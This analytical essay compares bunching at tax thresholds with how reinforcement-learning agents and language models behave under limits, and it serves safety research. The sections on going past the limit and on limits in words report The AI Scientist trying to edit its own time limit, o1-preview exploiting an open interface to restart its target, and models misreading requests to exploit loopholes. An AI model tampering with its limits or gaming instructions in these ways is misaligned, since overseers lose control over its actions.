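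Reynaert and Sallee also simulated who gained and who lost from the false ratings. Buyers who believed the ratings sometimes chose the wrong car and paid more for fuel than they expected. But gaming was cheaper for carmakers than meeting the limit honestly, and part of the saving reached buyers as lower prices. In most simulations, the lower prices more than made up for the buyers' mistakes, and Reynaert and Sallee (2021) reached the same conclusion in the published version. The harm fell on everyone affected by the emissions. At $40 per ton of carbon, the gap between official and actual emissions reductions was worth $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014.

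## What AI systems do when trained or told to stay within a limit

Carmakers know a rule before they design a car to meet it, but an AI system that learns by reinforcement learning usually has to discover the rule by trial and error. It tries things, receives a numerical reward, and gradually does more of whatever earned more reward. To teach it a limit, researchers add a second number, the cost, which typically goes up by one each time the system does something unsafe. They train it to collect as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within the limit.

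This setting has two advantages over tax data. Researchers can train the same kind of system without the limit to see what it would have done, and they can move the limit whenever they like.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The simplest way to discourage unsafe behaviour is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of unsafe behaviour. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers can't tell in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. The system learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

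Many methods therefore adjust the penalty during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, give the usual rule. After each round of practice, the training program compares the average cost with the limit and changes the penalty weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average cost − limit).

The weight cannot fall below zero. The system trains to maximize its reward minus the weight times its cost, and then the program updates the weight again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned penalty for breaking the limit, which rises while the system is over the limit and can fall while it is under.

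Suppose the agent who prefers 9 and faces a limit of 6 may now go past 6, but incurs a penalty equal to the weight for each unit it chooses. Its objective is −(x − 9)² minus the weight times *x*, so its best choice is 9 minus half the weight. With a step size of 1, the weight starts at zero and the agent chooses 9. That is 3 over the limit, so the weight rises to 3 and the agent next chooses 7.5. The weight then rises to 4.5 and the agent chooses 6.75. Both the weight and the agent's choice approach 6.

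An agent who prefers 4 is under the limit from the start, so its weight stays at zero and it keeps choosing 4. The two agents illustrate the two cases in the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, and the final weight of 6 is the λ calculated earlier for the agent who prefers 9. Researchers can read directly from the weight how strongly the limit constrains the agent, which they can't do at a tax threshold.

The penalty weight also falls whenever the system is under the limit, so unsafe behaviour is penalised less. When more unsafe behaviour brings more reward, the training program therefore moves the system up to the limit as well as down to it, like a tax authority that keeps changing the tax rate until average income hits a target. If the system ends up near the limit, that is good evidence that the limit binds, but it doesn't show that the system has learned where the limit is or is aiming for it.

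Real systems also take time to respond to a new weight. The table shows what happens if the agent who prefers 9 always reacts to the previous round's weight.

| Round | Choice if the agent reacts at once | Choice if it reacts one round late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 6.38 | 6 |
| 5 | 6.19 | 5.25 |
| 6 | 6.09 | 5.25 |
| 7 | 6.05 | 5.63 |
| 8 | 6.02 | 6 |

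The late agent reaches 6 sooner but then overshoots, because the weight kept growing while the agent was reacting to old values. Its choices swing around the limit before settling. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weight is in effect a running total of past violations, so it lags behind the system's current behaviour. Some newer methods also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, which dampens the swings.

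### Where the cost ends up

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives final costs for several methods on HASARD, a set of tasks in a first-person video game. The table shows results for the easiest level. The basic method uses the weight rule above, and the damped method adds the corrections for swings.

| Task | Limit | Final cost with no limit | Basic method | Damped method |
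|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 109.3 | 52.4 | 49.8 |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 172.9 | 52.0 | 50.5 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 475.6 | 45.0 | 43.9 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 52.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 41.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Without a limit, the systems' costs ranged from 14 to 476. With a limit, both methods brought the cost to within 13% of it on every task, except that the basic method was less accurate on the hardest level. There it finished at a cost of 31.9 on one task with a limit of 50 and at 9.7 on another with a limit of 5.

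In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built eight tasks for simulated robots, such as reaching a target while avoiding hazards or walking under a low ceiling. They trained systems on these tasks with the basic method under cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The final cost changed with the limit on all the tasks. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased the reward. This fits a pattern in which each additional unit of cost adds less reward than the one before.

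On two of the eight tasks, the limit of 25 did not bind at the easiest level because even systems trained with no limit finished under it, like the agent who prefers 4.

Other methods finished far above or far below the limit. One method that Yu and colleagues compared gives the system a running count of its remaining cost budget. On Precipice Plunge, its final cost was 424 against a limit of 50, not much better than with no limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested a method that updates its weight much as the basic method does but learns from a store of past experience. On two tasks with a limit of 25, its final costs were 5.4 and 0.4, while the basic method used most of the allowance and earned more reward.

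These cautious systems gave up reward they could have earned within the limit. Tomilin and colleagues found something similar on a hard walking task, where systems trained under the limit from the start used little of their allowance. Systems trained first without a limit and then with one made better use of it. The first group had probably not discovered the riskier behaviour that would have earned more reward, much as taxpayers can miss a credit's peak because they don't know where it is.

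Yu and colleagues' method starts to penalize cost before the average reaches the limit. On Armament Burden it finished at a cost of 12.8 with a reward of 19.5. The damped method used the full limit of 50 and earned only 9.0, so a system can reach its limit and still do badly at the task. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Yu and colleagues ran their own method afresh but took the other methods' results from an archive.

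Human players of the same games also stayed within the limits. On the hardest level, they averaged between 21.5 and 49.8 on the tasks with a limit of 50, and between 4.1 and 5.0 on those with a limit of 5. Each task's average covers only ten games.

The results varied a good deal more than the final averages show. Yu and colleagues also used five tasks in which simulated robots get more reward for moving faster but incur cost when they break a speed limit. The basic method's average final cost ranged from 13 to 28 across these tasks, against a limit of 25. On the task with a one-legged robot, the average was 14 but the standard deviation across five training runs was 19, so the runs must have ended at very different costs.

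Because the limit applies to the average, runs can end exactly at the limit without individual attempts bunching there. A robot with an average cost of 25 may have a cost of 10 on one attempt and 40 on the next.

### What the early benchmark could show

Much of this work follows Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. It contains 18 tasks in which simulated robots push boxes, press buttons or travel to a target while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving obstacles. Ray and colleagues measured how far each system exceeded its limit, compared with a system that had no limit. The basic method removed about 97% of the excess but earned only 24% of the reward that the system with no limit earned. A rival method that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update removed only about 41% of the excess but kept 78% of the reward.

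This measure treats every cost below the limit as zero excess, so it shows whether a system stayed within the limit but doesn't distinguish a cost of 24.9 from a cost of 3. The 2019 averages therefore don't show whether the systems' costs bunched at their limits.

Ray and colleagues argue that limits suit safety because there is usually a point beyond which lowering the cost further doesn't make a system usefully safer. If designers put the limit at that point, settling there does no harm, as with the lorries on the bridge that could safely carry 6 tonnes. But in these benchmarks the limit is just a number the researchers choose.

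Ray and colleagues acknowledge that critics think the approach only moves the problem, because designers can make mistakes in the cost just as they can in the reward. In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to push a block to a target. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard, but the block can pass through hazards freely. This is harmless in a simulation, but if the block were fragile, a robot could keep its cost low while pushing the block through every hazard on the way. The results would not show this, because benchmarks like these mainly report reward and cost. They are much better at showing that systems stop at a limit than at showing whether systems switch to something the limit does not cover.

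### Simulated taxpayers

In the AI Economist, which Salesforce researchers published in 2020, simulated workers trained by reinforcement learning gathered materials, traded and built houses, while another system learned to set their income tax rates. The developers said that some workers learned to lower their tax by moving income from one tax year to another.

Shifting income between years can reduce a worker's total tax when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 30% on the first 50 units of income each year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 40 in each of two years owes 24 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first year and 80 in the second owes 18. Timing income this way would leave a hole at 50 rather than a pile, like the reversed kink described earlier.

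*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced these workers with large language models, the kind of system that powers chatbots. The researchers gave 100 workers different skills, based on US census data, and short biographies, such as that of an entrepreneur who dislikes taxes. Each worker chose how many hours to work per week, from 0 to 100, and was told whether its last change had made it better or worse off. Another language model set the tax rates and revised them after every 128 rounds. The workers' wellbeing stopped changing within about 120 rounds of a new schedule, so they had time to adjust before the next revision.

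The tax schedules in this setup have kinks. One version uses the seven US federal tax brackets, and another uses three brackets, with thresholds at $90,000 and $160,000. But Karten and colleagues mostly report social welfare and the share of workers in each bracket. These shares don't show whether anyone stopped at a threshold, because a worker who earns $89,900 is in the same bracket as one who earns $60,000.

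Bunching would be hard to see in a simulation with 100 workers. In 2024, the US marginal income tax rate for a single person rose from 12% to 22% at $47,150 of taxable income. With an elasticity of 0.25, the isoelastic model predicts that people who would otherwise earn up to about $1,440 above this threshold would reduce their income to it. If roughly 1% of workers would otherwise have been in each $1,000 of income near the threshold, one or two of the 100 would bunch. The simulation would need thousands of workers for a researcher to look for a spike.

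### Limits in words

Most people who use a language model direct it with instructions rather than training, and instructions can be ambiguous. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes tests in which a model's standing instructions conflicted with an ambiguous request from a user. The models selectively misread the request so that they could follow their standing instructions.

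Suppose a model's instructions tell it to keep as many coins as possible, and a user asks it for some of them. Giving one coin literally satisfies the request, although the user clearly expected more. To exploit this ambiguity, the model has to keep track of its own goal, work out what the user wants, and notice that the two conflict and that the request has more than one meaning.

The single coin resembles the 17.9-inch arrow shaft that escaped the US tax, because the model gives up the least by making the smallest gift that counts as "some". But the experimenters gave the models the conflicting goal, so the results show that models can use a loophole when they have a reason to, but don't show how often they look for one in ordinary use.

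A model may also stop at a boundary for reasons that have nothing to do with its goal. In one experiment in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), twelve models could accept or reject each of a series of offers in a bargaining game. In the usual version, accepting always earns points. In another version, rejecting an offer earned a guaranteed 40 points, so a model maximizing its points should have rejected anything less.

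Only one of the twelve models set its threshold for accepting offers where the payoffs implied it should be. Two moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, and two moved theirs the wrong way. One accepted every offer in all 540 of its games, across both versions of the game, even when it was offered 10 points and could have had 40. Another developed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and set it where people typically do instead of where the payoffs implied.

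That last model had probably learned the human threshold from its training text. If it had been tested on only one version of the game, its behaviour could have looked like a sensible response to the payoffs. Similarly, a model that stops at a $100 spending limit may be responding to the limit, or it may just tend to choose round numbers, as many Pakistani taxpayers did.

### Going past the limit

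The agents who faced a cap of 6 could not go past it or change it. AI systems often can.

The training methods that settle near a limit regularly exceed it along the way. In one of Yu and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, a four-legged robot trained with the basic method finished at an average cost of 22.5, under its limit of 25, but it was over the limit at 39% of the training updates. For a two-legged robot the figure was 42%. Yu and colleagues' own method reduced these figures to 7% and 13%. Such violations matter little in a simulator, but on a real robot each one could mean a collision.

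Some methods also end up over the limit. A version of the adjustable penalty that learns from stored experience finished with costs of about 42 and 44 on two tasks with a limit of 25, because the penalty had not brought the cost down far enough, not because the system had found a loophole.

Language models that can run programs have other ways to get past a limit. In 2024 Sakana AI published The AI Scientist, a system that plans and runs machine-learning experiments by itself. Its developers had set a time limit on each experiment. When some ran over, the system tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

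The same year, OpenAI reported a similar incident with its model o1-preview during a hacking exercise. The program the model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model searched the network and found an interface, left open by mistake, that controlled the test's programs. It used the interface to start a new copy of the target, set up to print the answer.

In both cases the system could change or get around the limit. If a system can edit its own time limit, extending it is another way to raise its score, so the system may never settle at the original limit. These are single incidents, though, and they don't show how often a system under a limit stays inside it, stops right at it or goes past it.

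### A bunching test for AI agents

Nobody appears to have applied the economists' bunching estimator to an AI system's behaviour. Such a test would be easier to run than the tax studies, because a researcher can give the same agent the same task thousands of times and randomly assign a limit to each run.

Suppose an agent has to write a market report and can buy data for a dollar per item. More data makes for a better report, and the agent gets a higher score for a better report. In 1,000 runs it has no spending limit. In another 1,000, its instructions allow it to spend at most $63. The results might look like this:

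| Dollars spent | Runs with no limit | Runs with a limit of $63 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 300 | 300 |
| 31 to 59 | 270 | 400 |
| 60 to 63 | 30 | 230 |
| More than 63 | 400 | 70 |

The runs with no limit provide the counterfactual distribution, so there's no need to fit a polynomial or guess the shape of the distribution near the threshold. The excess mass just inside the limit is 200 runs. If the limit had no effect on agents that would have spent less than $63, then of the 400 that would have gone over, 200 stopped just inside the limit, 130 stopped well inside it and 70 still went over.

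Other groups of runs could have limits of $41 or $87. If the limit causes the bunching, the bunching should move with it, as it did when Pakistan changed its turnover tax. Limits that aren't round numbers also make it easier to distinguish the limit's effect from a tendency to choose round numbers.

A limit of $63 gives an agent that would have spent $20 no reason to change, so the first row of the table should still have 300 runs. If it had only 150, some agents must have treated the limit as an amount they were supposed to spend, much as German workers treated the official retirement age as the time to stop working. A researcher could test this by adding runs in which extra data does not improve the report. In those runs, the pile at the limit should disappear if the limit was holding agents' spending down, and remain if they were treating it as a target.

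The way the limit is enforced would also affect the results. If the payment system refuses the 64th dollar, agents can't spend more than $63, and a pile at $63 shows only that they would have kept spending. The same problem arises when software cuts off a model's answer at a maximum length. To find out whether agents obey a limit, the researcher has to let them exceed it.

Agents that can see a running total should be able to stop close to the limit. Those that have to estimate the total should leave a wider gap, as the safety-margin calculation predicts. A word limit would probably produce a broad hump instead of a spike, since language models do not count words exactly while writing.

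To look for close substitutes, the researcher would record activity the limit doesn't cover, such as how many free searches each agent makes, how long it works, and whether it asks other agents to buy data for it. If agents with a limit make 50% more free searches than those without one, the limit has shifted some of their effort to free searches. Researchers can rarely make this comparison with human data. The researcher could also use the payment records to check whether agents report their spending truthfully, which many French firms did not do with their headcounts.

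Unlike a thousand taxpayers, a thousand runs of one model differ only by chance and in whatever the researcher varies, so they describe how that model behaves on that task. To draw broader conclusions, the researcher would need to repeat the test with different tasks and models and report each model separately. An average across the twelve models in the bargaining game would have hidden that only one of them set its threshold at the point implied by the payoffs.

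## How far the evidence on people and firms carries over to AI

Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy describes the pattern as "sometimes observed in humans", though it concedes that people obeying the law make "poor analogies for mathematical algorithms". It argues that in some cases people expect no legal or social penalty for following the letter of a law and ignoring its spirit. When lawmakers ban or penalize a profitable strategy in those cases, people very often switch to a similar one that barely escapes the wording. So the theory holds in practice for at least some agents.

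This is a modest conclusion. It covers only people who expect to get away with exploiting the wording, and no cases or counts support the words "very often". It also concerns close substitutes, whereas most of the human data concern piles at numerical thresholds. Anyone who wants to use those piles to predict what a particular AI system will do needs four premises:

- People at thresholds are there because they are optimizing.
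- The AI system's objective is still rising when it reaches its limit.
- The system can search and control its behaviour well enough to land at the limit.
- The limit holds, so that going past it is impossible or not worth the cost.

### Why people are at the threshold

Some bunching is hard to explain unless people or firms were optimizing. When Pakistan suspended its turnover tax, the bunching of companies at the old kink disappeared, and when the tax returned at a higher rate, companies bunched at a different point. Most American taxpayers who bunched had the income that gave them the largest refund, and when that income level changed, some of them adjusted to it.

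Other bunching has less to do with money. In Germany, the response to official retirement ages was seven times as large as the response to financial incentives alone. *‘Earned, Not Given’?* (Dolls and Krolage, 2023) studied a 2014 reform that lowered the full retirement age by up to two years for Germans with long contribution histories and presented the new age as the reference age for retirement. Bunching at the new age was 83% higher than in the control group. We can't attribute all of that to the way the age was presented because, as Seibold points out, reforms of this type change the official age and the financial incentives together. Seibold also cites work on marathon runners, who bunch at reference points even though no tax is involved.

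A marathon runner who speeds up to finish in under four hours is also optimizing, but she wants the number itself. The prediction about AI concerns an agent that would go further if it could, and bunching in finish times just under four hours is no evidence of that. An AI agent that treated its spending limit as a target would be like the runner. Rewording the limit might stop it from doing so, but would not remove another agent's desire to spend more.

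Misreporting raises a different problem. The French firms that falsely declared 49 employees and the Americans who invented self-employment income were optimizing, since a false figure was the easiest way to reach the favourable side of the threshold. But their behaviour shows only that bunching occurs in records the optimizer controls. An AI agent that wrote its own expense reports could produce the same bunching without changing what it spent.

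Published cases may also overrepresent bans that led to a close substitute. Suppose governments ban 100 profitable strategies, and 30 of the bans lead to a close substitute. Writers describe 20 of those 30, because a case like the eight-seat motorcycle makes a good story, but only one of the 70 bans that worked. Then about 95% of the published cases involve a close substitute, although the true share is 30%.

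This is less of a problem for the studies of tax thresholds. Economists have published failures to find bunching, for example among Swedish wage earners and at Spain's limits for the lower company tax rate. Their data also include people who didn't respond, such as the 90% of Pakistani wage earners who stayed in a dominated region, whereas collections of anecdotes about loopholes leave such people out.

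Optimization explains some bunching well, but it poorly explains why German retirements bunch at age 65. Often only a minority of the people who would gain by optimizing do so. To predict AI behaviour from that minority, we need a reason to think that AI systems resemble them more than they resemble everyone else.

### Whether the system would go further

Bunching at a tax threshold shows that the bunched taxpayers would have earned more without it, but we can't infer from this whether an AI agent with a $63 limit would prefer to spend $80 or $20. In the example with a cap of 6, the spike shows that 40% of the agents prefer values above 6. That helps predict the preferences of another agent from the same population, but an AI system doesn't come from the population of taxpayers.

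People also have reasons to stop that an AI system may lack. A taxpayer gets tired, and each extra hour of work leaves her an hour less for other things. A system that scores a point for each paperclip has no such reason to stop, so human data would understate how likely its limits are to bind. Human data would overstate that likelihood for a system whose task is to answer a question in two sentences, with a limit of a thousand words.

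The case for expecting AI systems to press against their limits is theoretical and comes from edge instantiation. Arbital gives the example of a system that maximizes human safety and drives human freedom to zero, because freedom isn't part of its objective. If its makers limited how much it could restrict people, it would restrict them right up to that limit, since each further restriction adds a little safety.

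Arbital also lists designs that might avoid this, though it treats all of them as unsolved problems. A system that cared about everything its makers care about, including freedom, would stop restricting people of its own accord. A limited optimizer would invent only solutions that people consider ordinary. A third kind of system would prefer plans that change little in the world. Tax data cannot show whether a given system has any of these properties, because that depends on how its makers built and trained it.

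### Whether anyone would build such a system

Paul Christiano's comment on the article also challenges this premise. He wrote that nobody was likely to build a maximizer with ad hoc penalties, and he took the article's reasoning as an argument against a way of building AI, not as a forecast of what AI will do. He thought any design with this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons too, so reasonable people would work on designs that could succeed or on ones with subtler flaws. He argued that designers who want something they can't define explicitly have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicitly defined quantity.

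Christiano also suggested that, read charitably, AI researchers who dismiss the problem may mean that sophisticated systems won't pursue explicit goals at all. In that case, a story about an AI that maximizes happiness only confirms their view.

The central question in Yudkowsky's reply was whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expected Christiano to say no and point to approval agents, which take the actions a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also turn out to maximize once someone worked out their architecture in more detail. He promised to edit the article to trace the problem to maximizing in a rich domain where nobody can write down values precisely. On that account, avoiding ad hoc penalties would not be enough to prevent the problem.

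Much of this disagreement depends on how widely the system searches. An approval agent that picks its overseer's favorite from ten ordinary actions will choose an ordinary action, but one that picks from ten million may choose an action the overseer rates highly by mistake. The overseer's rating then works like any other flawed objective, and an agent that searches hard enough will find the rating's errors.

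Some developers have used the design that Christiano called doomed. The usual methods for training robots to respect a constraint maximize a stated reward minus a penalty, although the penalty adjusts automatically and the robots are mostly simulated, with few options. This doesn't show that anyone would build an advanced system that way.

Lawmakers can't choose what taxpayers want, so they can only attach penalties to goals that people already have. This is close to the design that Christiano expected AI developers to reject. Human evidence is therefore most useful when developers are using rules to control a system that has picked up a goal they didn't intend. It is much less useful if developers can shape the goal itself.

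### Landing at the limit

Much of people's failure to bunch comes from frictions, such as not knowing the rules or the difficulty of changing jobs. Without friction, bunching among Pakistani wage earners would have been about ten times as large. A software agent can read its limit in its instructions, check a running total after every purchase and change its plans almost immediately. This suggests that an agent with a reason to stop at the limit would do so more reliably than people.

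However, part of the lumpiness that Anagol and colleagues measured may come from the options other people offer, which would limit an AI agent too. If data is sold only in $20 packages, an agent with a $63 limit can spend at most $60, however capable it is.

Greater skill may also reduce bunching. A French owner who wants more workers but only knows how to expand the existing company will stop at 49. An owner with a good lawyer might set up a second company and hire another 49. A more capable AI agent would likewise be better both at hitting its limit and at finding something the limit doesn't cover. Bunching could therefore sharpen as agents improve, then shrink as they find substitutes. We can't predict when it would start to shrink from estimates of human friction, because these measure how many people fail to reach the threshold, not how many would find a way around it with more skill.

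Learned habits could keep an AI system away from the limit or put it there for no good reason. Language models may bunch at round numbers and customary ages as people do, without pursuing any goal, much as one model in the bargaining game placed its threshold where people typically do. Human data would then predict the models' behaviour quite well, but not because the models were optimizing.

Satisficing, or stopping at an outcome that is good enough, should also weaken the tendency to end up at an extreme, but according to Arbital it probably wouldn't remove that tendency. Suppose an agent accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of filling a cauldron. Adding four buckets of water and shutting down would pass, but so would flooding the room. If one step in the agent's reasoning ranks the acceptable plans by some other measure, such as how little disk space they need, flooding the room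 may rank first. The agent might also accept building a second agent that maximizes as a good enough way to reach its target.

These possibilities show that a satisficer isn't guaranteed to be safe, but not that satisficers usually go to extremes. If flooding the room is one of a thousand acceptable plans and nothing in the agent's reasoning favours it, the agent will rarely choose it.

An agent may also leave a safety margin on purpose, as polluting plants seem to do, and that margin would shrink as the agent gained more precise control. But a margin that comes from cautious training, as in the systems that finished far below their cost limits, might stay the same however precise the agent became.

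### When crossing is cheap

People bunch at tax thresholds because crossing them costs money, and usually because someone might check. Spanish restaurants, for example, had less to fear from closer inspection than metal manufacturers did, and bunched less. How would bunching change if the penalty for crossing a threshold became weaker?

Suppose the agents whose preferred values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 can exceed the limit of 6 at the risk of a fine. An agent who prefers 9 loses (9 − 6)², or 9, by stopping at 6. If the fine is 40 and inspectors catch one violator in ten, the expected fine is 4, so she exceeds the limit. She goes all the way to 9 because the fine doesn't depend on how far she goes. An agent who prefers 7 would gain only 1 by exceeding the limit, so she stays at 6.

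| Expected fine | Agents who stop at 6 | Agents who go past 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 40% | 0% |
| 9 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 40% |

The agents who want to go furthest past the limit are the first to exceed it. With an expected fine of 4, everyone still at the limit has a preferred value between 6 and 8. A researcher who studied only those at the limit would conclude that it was restraining agents who wanted to go slightly past it, and would miss the agents with the strongest reasons to break it.

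An AI system may not respond to a possible fine the way a taxpayer does. Developers usually apply penalties during training, and the system's later behaviour depends on what it learned from them. If they penalized only the violations they noticed, the system had no reason to learn to avoid the others. A system can also learn the limit as a rule and keep to it when nobody is checking, as many taxpayers do. Which of these happens depends on the training, and can't be inferred from the amount of bunching at a tax notch.

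Where software refuses any payment over the limit, the premise holds automatically unless the agent finds another way to pay. But some agents have been able to tamper with their limits, as the AI Scientist tried to do. The closest human parallel is a company lobbying to raise a threshold, which bunching estimates don't measure.

### How much evidence about people should move a forecast

Physicists have a similar problem with black holes. Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s that black holes emit heat radiation, but it would be too faint to detect against the background of space. Some physicists therefore look for equivalent radiation, in the form of sound, in laboratory systems whose equations match those for a black hole, such as fluids that flow faster than sound travels through them. Philosophers disagree about whether finding it would be evidence about black holes.

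Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, used probabilities to analyse whether a result in a fluid can support a prediction about a black hole. In their model, matching equations are not enough. The fluid result supports the prediction only if both cases depend on a shared assumption that is still uncertain. Here, that assumption is that physics at extremely small scales makes little difference to the radiation.

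The Kuhn-Tucker conditions also describe a taxpayer and a robot equally well if both maximize something, but they give no reason to believe that a particular robot maximizes anything.

Suppose the shared assumption is that agents who would gain by going further usually stop at a limit they can see, and a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. She gives a study of a human threshold a 90% chance of finding bunching if the assumption is true and a 30% chance if it is false, because round numbers and reference points also cause bunching. She gives a certain AI agent a 60% chance of stopping at its spending limit if the assumption is true and a 20% chance if it is false. She goes no higher than 60% because the agent might not want to spend that much, or might get past the limit.

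Before she sees any data, her forecast for the agent is halfway between 60% and 20%, or 40%. Then a study finds bunching. The probability of the shared assumption rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and her forecast rises to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. More studies with the same result have less and less effect:

| Human studies that find bunching | Probability of the shared assumption | Forecast that the AI agent stops at its limit |
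|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% |
| Very many | almost 100% | almost 60% |

Adding more human studies cannot raise the forecast above 60%. Dardashti and colleagues found the same saturation when they added more kinds of laboratory system to their model. The remaining uncertainty is about whether this agent would spend more without its limit and whether the limit holds, and studies of taxpayers don't settle either question. The table also treats the studies as independent, but many bunching studies use the same method on the same kind of threshold, so a second one would add less than the table shows.

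Evidence has little effect on an assumption the researcher already believes. If she had started 95% sure of it, the first study would have raised her forecast only from 58% to 59%. Dardashti and colleagues likewise show that physicists learn less about black holes from experiments on well-understood materials than from experiments on poorly understood ones. We would also learn little about AI from a study of professional tax planners, whose motives nobody doubts.

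Suppose she tests the agent itself by running it many times with and without a limit. The test finds a pile 90% of the time if the agent stops at limits and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If there is a pile, her forecast rises from 40% to 86%. If there isn't, it falls to 7%. Even if many human studies had first raised her forecast to 60%, a test with no pile would lower it to 14%. The direct test changes her forecast much more than the human studies do because it tests all the premises at once for this agent, including the ones that people and AI systems don't share.

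### Evidence about systems that don't exist yet

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reject the inference from fluids to black holes altogether. They argue that it is circular, because it assumes that the theory behind both models applies to black holes, which is part of what needs confirming, and that building more laboratory systems doesn't help. They do accept that such an experiment can be a "proof of concept", which is close to how Arbital uses the human cases, as a sign that the argument works for at least some real agents.

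Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, reply that inferences of this kind can be circular and still provide some support. In 1610, Galileo saw a wavy line between the light and dark parts of the Moon, compared it with sunrise over mountains on Earth, and concluded that the Moon had mountains. He had no independent proof that light behaved the same way there, but the resemblance was a reason to believe him. Nappo and Cangiotti draw on the philosopher Mary Hesse to set three conditions for such support. The similarities must be recognizable before anyone makes the argument, it must be a serious possibility that the same connection holds in both cases, and there must be no known difference that directly undermines the conclusion.

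The human evidence easily meets the first of Hesse's conditions, since people and AI agents both face limits on what they may spend or do. It arguably meets the second when the AI system plans towards a goal. Known differences between people and AI agents are a bigger problem. Taxpayers stop at a threshold because they cannot change it, so the evidence may not carry over to an AI agent that can rewrite its own limit.

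Researchers don't have to settle this dispute for existing AI systems, because they can test those systems directly. For more advanced future systems, tests of today's systems are also an argument by analogy. They are better evidence than human data where the training methods and the type of limit stay the same. But Arbital warns that problems like edge instantiation might not appear in an early system, or might appear in a harmless form that looks easy to fix. People who rely on experiments could then wrongly believe they had solved these problems.

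This warning weakens the evidence from bad test results as well as clean ones. If a clean result were equally likely whether or not the prediction about advanced systems was true, a bad result would be too, and finding a loophole in today's system would be no evidence. A more reasonable reading is that the problem shows up early only some of the time. Suppose a weak system exploits a loophole in 30% of tests if the prediction is true and in 10% if it is false. Then each test in which it exploits a loophole triples the odds that the prediction is true, and each clean test lowers them by about a fifth.

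### Which prediction gains most

The evidence on people and firms best supports the prediction that behaviour piles up exactly at the limit. The spikes in the weights of Japanese cars were 10 kilograms wide and moved when the rule changed, which is hard to explain unless carmakers were aiming for the regulatory thresholds. If an AI system would otherwise go further, knows where the limit is, controls its behaviour precisely and can't gain by crossing it, we should expect it to stop very near the limit. I am quite confident of this, and would test each system to find out whether it meets those conditions.

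The evidence on people adds almost no support to the prediction that the limit will bind. The best support comes from the training experiments in which systems without a limit ran up costs far above the limits that researchers later imposed. Even this evidence depends on the task, since the unrestricted systems stayed under the limit on two of eight robot tasks.

Evidence from people supports the prediction that a blocked system will switch to a close substitute in a way that evidence from simulated robots can't yet. People have an enormous range of options, and lawmakers have spent centuries trying to close off some of them. In a few cases, the switching has been counted. When Pakistani partnerships disappeared after a tax rise, about 55% of their owners then reported income as sole proprietors. Still, the evidence consists mostly of cases that somebody found striking enough to record.

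At least one early computer program did the same. Around 1981, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders, and the program proposed using warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones from the rear. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to make swapping slower. Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole was to have damaged ships sink themselves so that they would not slow down the rest of the fleet. Lenat worked closely with the program, so some of the credit is his. One wargame also can't show how often a rule change works as intended.
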